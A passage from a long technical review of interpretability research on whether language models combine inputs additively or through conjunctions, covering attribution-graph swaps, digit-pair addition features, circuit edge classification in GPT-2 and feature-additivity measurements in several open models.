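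The swap shows that the state is an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the state combines with "capital" by an AND, because California would also raise Sacramento if the model only added the two contributions. Lindsey and colleagues also selected this example. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs.

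### Swaps across fifty states

Reading one such graph by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automated the grouping and tested it on many more questions, using the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For each question, a language model writes four or five short test prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on the words where it is most active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the Texas group, and one that peaks on the "is" before "Austin" joins "Say (Austin)". For the Dallas question, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

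Birardi and Paulo then tried to replace one state with another for every ordered pair of the fifty states. They subtracted twice the contribution of the original state's features, added 20 times that of the new state's, and checked whether the model produced the new state's capital. Unlike in Anthropic's experiments, attention could respond to the change. The random control used the same number of features, spread over the layers in the same way but taken from outside the labelled groups. Another control used the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, up to the same total influence.

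| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups, default settings | Random features, default settings | Labelled groups, tuned | Random features, tuned | Most influential features, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 23.5% | 0.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
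| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% (56 pairs) |

The tuned figures are optimistic because they count a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works, either at the default strength or at one found by a search. The default settings better show what the labels achieve without a search. The random controls also got a choice of three feature sets and a search over strengths, but their success rate for capitals fell from 4.6% to 0.7% with tuning. That can't happen when tuning keeps the best result, so the two figures were presumably scored differently. The labelled groups still beat the random features by a wide margin in three of the four kinds of question. For paintings, the difference between the labelled groups and the most influential features was not statistically significant.

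The method also gave similar results to human labelling in the one case where a comparison was possible. With Texas as the new state and each of the other 49 as the original, the automated groups produced "Austin" for 40 states and a published set of hand-labelled groups for 38. The most influential features produced it for at most 6. The hand-labelled groups used far fewer features than the automated ones, about four per swap instead of nearly a hundred.

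For capitals, changing only the city features succeeded in 8.3% of pairs, only the state features in 24.1%, and only the answer features in 19.8%. Changing the state and answer features together succeeded in 43.6%, but also changing the city features reduced this to 31.5%. The state features alone can therefore redirect some answers, which is consistent with the state being an intermediate step. Every prompt in this set asks for a capital, so the relation never changes and the experiment can't measure whether the state and "capital" act jointly, just as patching between Merkel and Biden can't identify what handles "leader".

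Suppressing random features removed the original capital from the output in 83.4% of pairs, compared with 92.8% for the labelled groups. In the other three kinds of question, suppressing random features removed the original answer more often than suppressing the labelled ones did. The disappearance of an answer is therefore weak evidence that the suppressed features represented it. Lindsey and colleagues have stronger evidence for the original Dallas graph, because suppressing a group in Haiku changed the output to a particular kind of word.

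The other result concerns labels. Birardi and Paulo found 119 features with the same role in the Dallas and Oakland graphs, and these carried about half of the influence in each. Another 29 features appeared in both graphs under different labels, including 15 that their method labelled "Say (Austin)" for Dallas and "Say (Sacramento)" for Oakland. A feature that is active in both cases can't be specific to Austin. It may respond to "capital" alone, so a reader who took the label literally would count a one-input feature as a conjunction of state and relation. (Dallas and Oakland are also an unusually similar pair, at about the 93rd percentile for overlap.)

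### Taking both steps or skipping one

Individual graphs can't show how often models take both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each step separately on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they checked whether a prompt that refers to Wonder indirectly increases the model's internal recall of him more than a prompt that refers to someone else. For the second, they checked whether increasing that recall helps the model use what it knows about his mother.

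For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed evidence of both steps. Averaged over all types, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second step and for the whole chain. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second. A prompt can pass both tests even when a shortcut contributes most of the answer, as might happen if the model had often seen Wonder's mother mentioned along with the song. So these figures don't measure the share of answers that come from composing two facts.

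*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) deals with this by excluding questions whose subject and answer often occur together in training text, and questions that a model could guess without the subject. One of its examples asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The Dallas question would probably be excluded for the first reason, since Dallas and Austin often appear together in text. A success rate on questions like Dallas therefore overstates how often a model composes two facts, while a rate on the filtered questions is weak evidence of how models answer everyday prompts, where shortcuts are available.

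A language model trained under controlled conditions can know two facts and still fail to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses questions about 100,000 individuals, such as the birthday of someone's friend. It reports 97% overall accuracy for the baseline models on individuals held out from part of the training. But even when a model gave both the friend's name and the friend's birthday correctly, it mostly failed to answer the combined question.

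Models can learn to work through the intermediate entities, though. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) shows that models can learn to answer questions with up to four steps, such as a chain of instructors, teachers and advisors, but only with a lot of training data. The last token before the answer was the only position from which trained classifiers could read all four entities in the chain. Each entity was one of 100, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. The earlier entities matter in shallower layers and the later ones in deeper layers.

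The same order appears in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which reads word probabilities from each layer of a model. By layer 5, the bridge entity has a high probability at the position of the first relation. After that layer, the probability of the final answer starts to rise at the position of the second relation. This suggests that some of the failures happen because the model stores the second fact only in layers before the first step finishes, so the bridge entity arrives too late to be used.

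Whether a model composes two steps is a separate question from whether its inputs act jointly. In the Dallas question, the last step can be a sum whether the model goes through Texas or takes the shortcut. Sums are less likely to work for chains of relations that share their answers. If a person's teacher, instructor and advisor can each be any of the same hundred people, the person and the relation will usually form crossed facts that no sum can fit, so each step will usually need a conjunction. Ordinary questions about places and people require conjunctions less often, so a high rate of composition on them wouldn't by itself mean a high rate of conjunctions.

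### Pairs of final digits

Addition requires a conjunction because the last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of both numbers, and neither alone gives any information about it. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. One set of features computes the rough size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. In parallel, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call the pair features "lookup table" features because together they act like a memorised table of one-digit sums.

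To see what each feature responds to, researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activation at the equals sign. They plotted the activations on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature that depends on only one number appears as stripes. A feature that responds only to a particular pair of last digits appears as isolated points. Features for the approximate size of the sum appear as diagonal bands.

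For three such features, the table shows how much a sum of separate effects, one for each number, can explain. It treats each feature as either on or off.

| Idealised feature | Pattern on the grid | Sums that activate it | Variation explained by separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second number ends in 9 | Stripes | 1,000 | 100% |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Isolated points | 200 | 16% |
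| The sum ends in 5 | Separate diagonal lines | 1,000 | 0% |

The last row is zero because exactly one in ten sums ends in 5 for any given value of either number. By comparison, a sum of separate effects explained two thirds of the variation in the simple two-input AND neuron across its four input combinations. A feature for a pair of digits is much harder to mistake for an adder because eight of the ten possible digits on each side leave it inactive whatever the other digit is.

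This is among the cleanest evidence of a conjunction in a production model. The grid contains every combination of the two inputs, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a value that stands for "absent". The inputs are digits in the prompt, so no one has to identify features first. The conclusion also holds for both logits and probabilities, since a sum of separate effects can't produce the right last digit on either scale.

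The parallelogram constraint explains why the model needs the pairs as an intermediate step. A single feature for "the sum is 5" that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because together those two sums contain the same digits as the first two. The model can avoid this by detecting each pair separately and then combining the pairs that have the same result, which is an OR over ANDs.

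Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature for 6 and 9 as responding to either order, 6 + 9 or 9 + 6. A single weighted sum over the first and second numbers can't do this without also firing for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, because its values for 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 add up to the same total as its values for 6 + 6 and 9 + 9. If the feature doesn't fire for either of those, an earlier step must be nonlinear, for example one that registers a 9 in either position but doesn't count it twice.

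Interventions support the role of these features. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the pair feature and the features for a sum ending in 5, but mostly left those for the size of the sum intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. This interpretation doesn't always hold, because suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Suppressing the pair feature spread the answers over a range of about five numbers.

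The pair feature also works outside plain arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal's founding, 1959, add up to the year of publication, 1995. Replacing the pair feature with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. They also found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. These cases show that the model reuses the feature, but the texts were selected because the feature was active. They don't include the near misses that make the grid informative, where only one of the two digits is present.

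The neat isolated points may be partly due to the transcoder, which learns features that are rarely active. Ameisen and colleagues say there is no guarantee that these features are the simplest way to divide up the computation. Other researchers they discuss describe the same arithmetic as combining periodic representations of the numbers, which would look less like a table. The two descriptions divide the conjunction among units differently, but any method that gets the last digit right has to combine the two numbers non-additively somewhere.

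The last step of the calculation may still be additive. The features for a sum near 92 promote a range of nearby numbers, and those for a final 5 promote 85, 95 and other numbers ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers did not change the last-digit features, so the branches are largely separate up to that point. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so adding the two effects is enough to select it.

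## Counting joint effects among input words and model components

Researchers chose the tasks in the cases so far because they expected to find something in them, so these cases are weak evidence of how often models combine inputs jointly. A few groups have tried to count joint effects. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections between a small model's components into ANDs, ORs and adders. Two other groups masked many combinations of words in a prompt to find which words act together.

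### Sorting the connections of GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues studied the smallest GPT-2 on three tasks. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so Mary is no longer a better answer than John. In the second, the model has to give a later year as the end of a war that began in 1517. In the third, it has to complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves", not "herself".

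The nodes of the circuit are attention heads and whole MLP layers, and each edge connects a node to a later one. An edge counts as an AND if it matters only under noising, an OR if it matters only under denoising, and an adder if it matters under both. The paper applied this rule with three search methods. ACDC tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. EdgePruning trains a mask over all the edges to find a small set that preserves the output.

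To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two edges with the same label from the same receiving node, repeating this 30 times per node. They measured the damage using KL divergence, which captures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did almost nothing. Removing two adder edges did much more damage than removing one.

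These are the right patterns, but the check is less independent than it looks. For a plain numerical output with two inputs, the extra damage from removing the second edge after the first equals the gain from restoring the second edge alone, which denoising already measures. The check mainly adds evidence that the pattern holds while the rest of the model runs normally, and it covers only the Mary and John task.

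### How the size of the circuits sets the counts

The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. Suppose the noising search keeps 100 edges and the denoising search keeps 60. At least 40 edges are then missing from the denoising circuit and count as ANDs, regardless of how the model combines its inputs. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they held the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Adders were labeled as ANDs when the denoising circuit was too small and as ORs when it was too large.

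Using one threshold for both searches wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 98% on the clean prompt and 50% on the corrupted one, and an edge adds 0.5 to the difference between Mary's logit and John's in both cases. Removing the edge from the clean run produces a KL divergence of about 0.003, while restoring it in the corrupted run produces about 0.031. With a threshold between these values, the searches would classify the edge as part of an OR rather than an adder, even though it adds the same amount in both runs.

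Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits the same number of edges. This forces the AND and OR sets to be equally large, which the paper doesn't discuss. If each circuit has 100 edges and they share 50, there are 50 ANDs, 50 ORs and 50 adders. For a task with 60 true AND edges, 10 true OR edges and 30 adders, two perfect searches would return 90 and 40 edges, so circuits of equal size can't reflect that ANDs outnumber ORs by six to one.

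The published proportions come from a combined circuit, which has its own limit on the number of edges, so this equality no longer has to hold. This circuit has a different bias, because adders get into it more easily than AND edges. ACDC and EAP add an edge's noising effect to its denoising effect, and EdgePruning averages the two masks. Under ACDC and EAP, an adder with an effect of 1 in both tests scores 2, while an AND edge with an effect of 1 only under noising scores 1.

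| Search method | Edges in the combined circuit |
|---|---|
| ACDC | AND, OR and adder edges in nearly equal numbers |
| EAP | Clearly fewer OR edges |
| EdgePruning | Mostly adders, with few AND or OR edges |

Chen and colleagues attribute the EdgePruning result to how the method optimises. An AND gate with two inputs requires two edges but yields one effect, so each edge looks half as valuable and the method tends to drop it. If they are right, the scarcity of ANDs comes from the search. On the Mary and John task with 5,000 edges, EdgePruning circuits from different random seeds also differed from one another by about 510 more edges when the search used noising alone than when it used both tests, probably because noising keeps one arbitrary input to each OR gate.

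### What the gates contribute and what they join

Chen and colleagues also replaced whole gates and measured the change in the output. Adders had by far the largest effect, while ANDs and ORs had smaller effects of similar size. This supports a mostly additive picture of these circuits, but the paper's definition favors adders, because an adder gate may have a single input while an AND or OR gate needs at least two. An important edge with no other edge to combine with therefore counts as an adder.

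The AND label has a related problem in circuits with several steps. Suppose node A passes a signal to node B, which copies it to node C, and C fires only if it also receives a signal from node D. Noising the edge from A to B breaks the output, and restoring that edge alone doesn't fix the output because D's signal is still missing. The edge is therefore labelled AND, although B has only one input. The paper notes that its analysis assumes a receiving node that connects directly to the output, but circuits for the Mary and John task have several layers of heads in between.

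The most informative result is that, in the ACDC circuit, AND gates almost always joined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. Chen and colleagues could check this because earlier research had already assigned functions to the heads in the Mary and John task. For example, an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it, needed input both from a head that detects repeated tokens and from a head that tracks the previous token. The heads that copy the right name to the output needed both the induction heads and the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. OR gates also spanned the shortest distances between layers, and adders the longest.

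This pattern makes it more plausible that the labels reflect something real, since the search had no information about the functions. It doesn't make the proportions meaningful, because the counts cover only three narrow tasks and only edges that a search had selected as important. The counts also treat an MLP layer as a single node. If two features reach a layer through the same edge and one of its 3,072 neurons computes their AND, the counts omit that conjunction.

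### Interactions among ten words

Masking input words avoids having to choose which model components to study. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University treats the whole model as a function of which words are present. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) chose ten words or phrases from each of 100 sentences and ran language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on all 1,024 combinations of present and masked words. They masked a word by replacing its embedding with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. They measured the log odds of the next token, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other tokens.

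They then fitted the 1,024 outputs with a sum of AND and OR terms, one of each for every subset of the words. An AND term adds its weight only if all the words in its subset are present, and an OR term adds its weight if at least one is. They minimised the total size of the weights while keeping the sum within a small tolerance of every output.

Of 2,048 possible terms, few had a noticeable weight. The average number of such terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the study's models, including its vision models. The 100 largest terms explained 99.7% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.997). In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), from the same group, give 50 to 150 interactions per prompt as typical. In one of their examples, "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the log odds of "variation".

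These figures show how compact the fit is, but they don't count conjunctions, because the terms can include single words. With ten words, ten of the terms could be the words' separate effects, so the model that averages 10.2 terms might have almost no joint effects. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well ten separate effects would fit on their own.

The fitting procedure can also fail to distinguish adders from ANDs. Suppose two words each add 1 to the output. Two single-word terms of 1 fit this exactly, but so do an AND term of 1 and an OR term of 1, because one word alone triggers only the OR and both words together trigger both terms. The weights total 2 in either case, so minimising the total does not favour the additive description, though a solver may well return it anyway. Whether an effect is labelled AND or OR also depends on which state counts as presence. *Quantifying In-Context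 Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) shows that an OR over present words equals an AND over masked words with its sign reversed.

The log-odds scale adds joint effects that are absent from the logits. In the invented Colosseum example from the section on recalling facts, the subject and the relation add exactly in the logits, but the log odds of "Italy" are −1.39 with neither input, −1.16 with the subject alone, −0.74 with the relation alone and 1.37 with both. The interaction term is 1.89, about two thirds of the total rise. This happens because the log odds compare "Italy" with all its rivals at once, and each input alone also raises rivals such as "Rome" or "France". A sum of the kind that Chughtai and colleagues describe would therefore count as a strong AND here.

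The cut-off for a noticeable interaction also differs between papers. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) and *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) count an interaction if it exceeds 5% of the strongest one. Zhang and colleagues use 2% of the average change in output from masking all the words. If masking all the words changes the output by 10 on average and the strongest interaction is 8, the cut-offs are 0.4 and 0.2.

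Lou and colleagues compared the interactions they extracted from pairs of models predicting the same token from the same prompt. The interactions that both models shared involved fewer words and mostly raised the score of the predicted token. Those found in only one model involved more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled. Lou and colleagues regard these as closer to noise. If they are right, many of the 50 to 150 interactions may have little to do with the prediction.

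### Longer texts

Trying every combination is impossible beyond a few dozen words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about a thousand by assuming that only a few groups of words matter. It writes the output as a sum of parity terms, each belonging to one group, whose sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's words is present.

The method masks words in coordinated patterns that combine many terms into a limited number of totals. If few terms are large, most totals contain at most one large term. Shifting the masks then changes that term's sign in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group, and an algorithm designed to correct errors in transmitted data identifies the group from the pattern. The method subtracts the term and repeats the process on what remains. It needs about 16,000 model runs for ten inputs and 43,000 for a thousand or more.

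Kang and colleagues compared this with the best sum of separate effects on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged whether film reviews were positive. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, answered DROP questions, which require arithmetic or sorting over a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives R² on texts with randomly masked words, or randomly masked sentences for HotpotQA.

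| Task and number of inputs | Separate effects only | With pairs | SPEX | Parity terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.48 | not feasible | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
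| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 | 73 |

The separate effects of individual words explain most of the variation in a model's output on short reviews, and pairs explain most of the rest. One such pair is "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" changes the predicted sentiment to negative. Larger groups matter more for questions over several documents. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, separate effects alone give a fit of 0.38, which rises to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with groups of three and 0.84 with groups of four.

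A single conjunction can produce a poor additive fit, though. When each input is masked half the time, as in these tests, an additive model explains two thirds of the variation in an AND of two inputs, but only 43% for an AND of three and 16% for an AND of five. So one AND of three supporting sentences would give an additive fit close to the 0.38 in the table. But it couldn't produce the rest of the row, because adding pairwise terms would raise its fit to 0.86.

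The number of parity terms also doesn't equal the number of ANDs. An AND of two words expands into four parity terms: a constant, one for each word and one for the pair. An AND of five words expands into 32, so a dozen or two such ANDs could account for the 370 terms in short reviews. The longest reviews have fewer terms than words, and many of those terms may involve only one word.

The review scores are the fairest test in the table because they are logits. The output for the two question tasks is the average log probability of the model's original answer, so additive logits can again produce interactions. The masks remove about half of the text, so every number reflects how a model handles badly damaged input, which may differ from how it handles the original.

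Kang and colleagues also checked the groups against sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer HotpotQA questions. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did, with fewer runs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators didn't say which parts of the marked text had to be combined, so agreement with them doesn't confirm the interactions themselves. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

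### Larger groups and their subsets

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of inputs has a strong parity term, the groups formed by leaving out one member usually do too. In reviews and image captions, more than 80% of these smaller groups did. They therefore fitted decision trees, which build larger groups from smaller ones by splitting on one word after another, and then converted the trees into parity terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the fit of the full trees.

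Butler and colleagues describe the models' interactions as hierarchical, which is correct in parity terms. But a strict AND of three words is also hierarchical in those terms. Its eight parity terms are equally large, so every subset of the three words has a strong term, even though no pair has any effect without the third word. The finding therefore doesn't show that smaller groups matter in their own right.

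They also found that a sum of separate effects stops improving as the number of masked runs grows, while the model with interactions keeps improving. On average, the model with interactions fitted the outputs 15% to 25% better than the sum. The small gap between SPEX and a sum on long DROP texts may therefore come from too few runs rather than additive behaviour.

The same method works on a model's components. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5,000 subsets, and recorded the accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They did this for early, middle and late layers. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, mainly because of interactions within a layer. Choosing which heads to keep based on interactions also gave better accuracy on the remaining questions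 than choosing them based on their separate effects.

As with the three heads in Llama 2, an interaction between heads in the same layer has to arise after those heads, and little computation follows the heads in the last layers. A likely source of the measured interactions is scoring by accuracy, which can make sums look like ANDs or ORs. The experiment also creates an interaction by scaling up a layer's remaining heads to compensate for the missing ones, so each head's contribution depends on how many others are on. That scaling would affect all depths, so it doesn't explain the increase in later layers.

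### No count over a random sample

None of these studies takes a random sample of neurons, heads or features, runs the model on ordinary text and counts how many respond only to inputs in combination. Lou and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as one of their two sources, but they measured the effect of selected words on whole predictions. Zhang and colleagues stress that these interactions belong to the entire network, not to particular neurons, so 50 groups per prompt can't be converted into a share of units. Voita and colleagues examined every neuron in the OPT models but didn't test whether the earlier tokens in a sequence made a difference. Chen and colleagues tested for joint dependence, but only on edges that a search had already selected as important.

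## How much of a model's behaviour a sum of feature effects explains

Ma and colleagues' October 2026 study comes closer to such a sample than the studies above, because it tests the features most active on a prompt, not components found by a search. It measures how well the separate effects of 16 features predict a model's output when only some of the 16 are present, but it doesn't count conjunctions either.

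### Removing features in random combinations

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues selected the 16 SAE features with the highest activations in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. They deleted a feature by subtracting its contribution to the stream, which is its activation times its direction. They left the rest of the stream unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives exactly the original run. After deleting some features, they ran the remaining layers and recorded one number for the model's behaviour.

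Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so the researchers sampled 384 at random for each prompt, keeping each feature with probability 1/2. They fitted a sum of a constant and one effect per feature (17 coefficients in total) to 256 of these subsets, and used the other 128 to test how well the sum predicts.

The additivity residual is the squared error of the best such sum divided by the variance of the behaviour across subsets. A residual of 0.05 means that the separate effects explain 95% of the variation. The pairwise share is the fraction of this residual that disappears when an effect is added for each of the 120 pairs of features. Sobol indices, an older and related measure, divide the variance of an output among single inputs and groups of inputs (*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, 2025). If each feature is kept or removed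 independently of the others, the additivity residual is 1 minus the sum of the single-input indices.

The six behaviours are copying a repeated name, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun in a biography, factual recall, a greater-than comparison, and the Mary and John task that Chen and colleagues used. The researchers measured all six in logits. They also checked the estimate on made-up functions. It returned the correct residual when they built in a known amount of pairwise interaction, and practically zero when they replaced the rest of the model with a linear readout.

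### What an AND leaves unexplained

These residuals can be compared with that of a perfect AND. Suppose the behaviour is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise, and each feature is independently present half the time. Let s1 be +1 if the first feature is present and −1 if it is absent, and define s2 in the same way for the second. The AND is then (1 + s1)/2 × (1 + s2)/2, which multiplies out to 1/4 + s1/4 + s2/4 + s1·s2/4. The three terms after the constant are uncorrelated, and each adds 1/16 to the variance. A sum of separate effects can reproduce the terms in s1 and s2 but not their product, so it leaves a third of the variance unexplained, as it did for the AND neuron.

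An AND of k inputs multiplies out to 2^k terms of equal size. One is constant and k involve a single input, so the residual is 1 − k/(2^k − 1), which is 0.33 for two inputs, 0.57 for three and 0.84 for five. The pairwise share falls from 1 for two inputs to 0.75 for three and 0.38 for five, because more of the terms in a larger AND involve three or more inputs.

An OR of two features multiplies out to 3/4 + s1/4 + s2/4 − s1·s2/4. It differs from the AND only in the constant and the sign of the product term, and neither affects the variance, so the OR also leaves 0.33 of the variance unexplained. An OR of more features likewise leaves the same fraction as an AND of that many. The residual therefore shows that features interact, but not whether they are combined by an AND.

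Real behaviours mix several effects, so it helps to calculate the residual for hypothetical mixtures of 16 features in which all effects are the same size.

| Invented behaviour | Residual |
|---|---|
| 16 features that add | 0 |
| 14 features that add, plus one AND of the other two | 0.017 |
| One feature that must be present for any of the other 15 to count | 0.059 |
| Eight ANDs, each of a separate pair | 0.33 |

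A strict AND as large as any other effect in the behaviour can therefore leave a residual below 0.02. The gate case is a stronger counterexample to the idea that a low residual is evidence that conjunctions are rare. The behaviour there consists entirely of 15 ANDs that share one input, the gate. Most of its variation comes from whether the gate is present, and a single effect captures that.

### The sign of an interaction

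A researcher can tell an AND from an OR by keeping the sign of the interaction, but the sign is easy to misread in experiments that remove features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports removing features in groups of three from a model of single-cell biology. Of 5,000 measured effects, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each feature separately, and 7 were larger. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once.

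Removing both inputs of an AND does no more damage than removing one, so the joint loss is half the sum of the separate losses. For three inputs, it is a third. With an OR, the joint loss is larger than the sum. In the biology model, the ratio of the joint loss to the sum was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. These ratios lie between those for strict ANDs and the ratio of 1 for adders, so the result is better evidence for partial ANDs than against them.

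*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has the same difficulty in a language model. In some layers, removing two French features together damaged the model's predictions of French text more than the two separate removals combined, and the paper calls the features synergistic. An OR, where either feature can make up for the loss of the other, would give this result. Plain addition would too, because the paper measures damage by the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right word. Suppose the right word leads its only rival by 4 logits and each feature contributes 2 of them. Removing one feature raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.127, and removing both raises it to 0.693. The joint rise is about three times the sum of the separate ones, even though the features' effects on the logits add exactly.

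A feature can also interact positively with one feature and negatively with another. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes a feature in Llama 3.2 1B for tokens that begin with J. It interacts positively with a feature in a later layer that helps the model handle names such as "Jacob", and negatively with a feature specific to "Jacob", which carries overlapping evidence. The additivity residual would combine both interactions into one number.

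### Residuals in three language models

Ma and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main comparison used one layer in each model, about two thirds to three quarters of the way through, and 1,000 prompts per behaviour. The table gives the median residual at that layer and, where they measured it, at the earliest layer they sampled.

| Behaviour | Gemma, layer 9 | Gemma, layer 22 | Mistral, layer 8 | Mistral, layer 24 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 21 |
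|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.177 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | – | 0.037 | – | 0.024 | – | 0.031 |
| Choice of pronoun | – | 0.035 | – | 0.049 | – | 0.082 |
| Factual recall | 0.172 | 0.053 | 0.266 | 0.055 | 0.282 | 0.077 |
| Mary and John | 0.226 | 0.042 | 0.127 | 0.015 | 0.215 | 0.042 |
| Greater than | 0.205 | 0.021 | – | 0.042 | 0.323 | 0.056 |

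At the main layers, a sum of separate feature effects explains 92% to 98% of the variation. This rules out a behaviour that consists mostly of ANDs between separate pairs of features, but not one that depends on a shared gate. At the earliest layers, the unexplained variation for the greater-than task in Llama is close to what a single AND of two features would leave.

In all three models, the residual for factual recall is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as the residual for copying at the main layers. This fits the evidence that selective reading limits the additive account of factual recall. But the comparison isn't quite like for like, because the researchers scored factual recall by the answer's logit alone and the other behaviours by a difference between two logits. A change that shifts every logit together, such as a change in the final normalisation, affects a single logit but cancels in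 a difference.

Pairs account for most of what the single effects miss. In Mistral, the pairwise share was between 0.76 and 0.87 for every behaviour except the greater-than task, and in Gemma it was as low as 0.28 for that task. These figures are probably too low, because estimating the 137 coefficients of the pairwise model from 256 measurements roughly doubles the error on new subsets, while estimating the 17 for single effects adds only about 7%. Ma and colleagues warn against treating the second residual as precise.

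They trust the ordering of subsets more. The rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour (1 if the order is the same) averaged 0.978 with single effects and 0.996 with pairs, and it rose in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. When they used the predictions to pick the subset with the strongest behaviour, their choice fell short of the best one by 2.7% of the range with single effects and 0.5% with pairs. Extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement, because replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random groups of three gave worse rankings in all 18 cases.

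The sum is good enough for many purposes. For example, a researcher who compares two sets of features at these layers by adding up each set's effects will rarely be wrong about which set supports an answer more strongly.

### Whether the features deserve the credit

Some of this additivity could come from the later layers and not from the SAE's choice of features. The comparison with rotated coordinates, which are 16 mixtures of the original contributions with the same total, addresses this. The SAE's features had the lower median residual all 18 times. Random subsets of the mixtures change the stream by the same average amount, and with the same spread, as random subsets of the original contributions, so the size of the disturbance is unlikely to explain the difference.

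The SAE's advantage varied widely. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the residuals were 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the mixtures. For the greater-than task in the same model, they were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features did better on only 54% of prompts. SAE features are therefore usually better units for an additive description than arbitrary ones, but the difference is sometimes very small.

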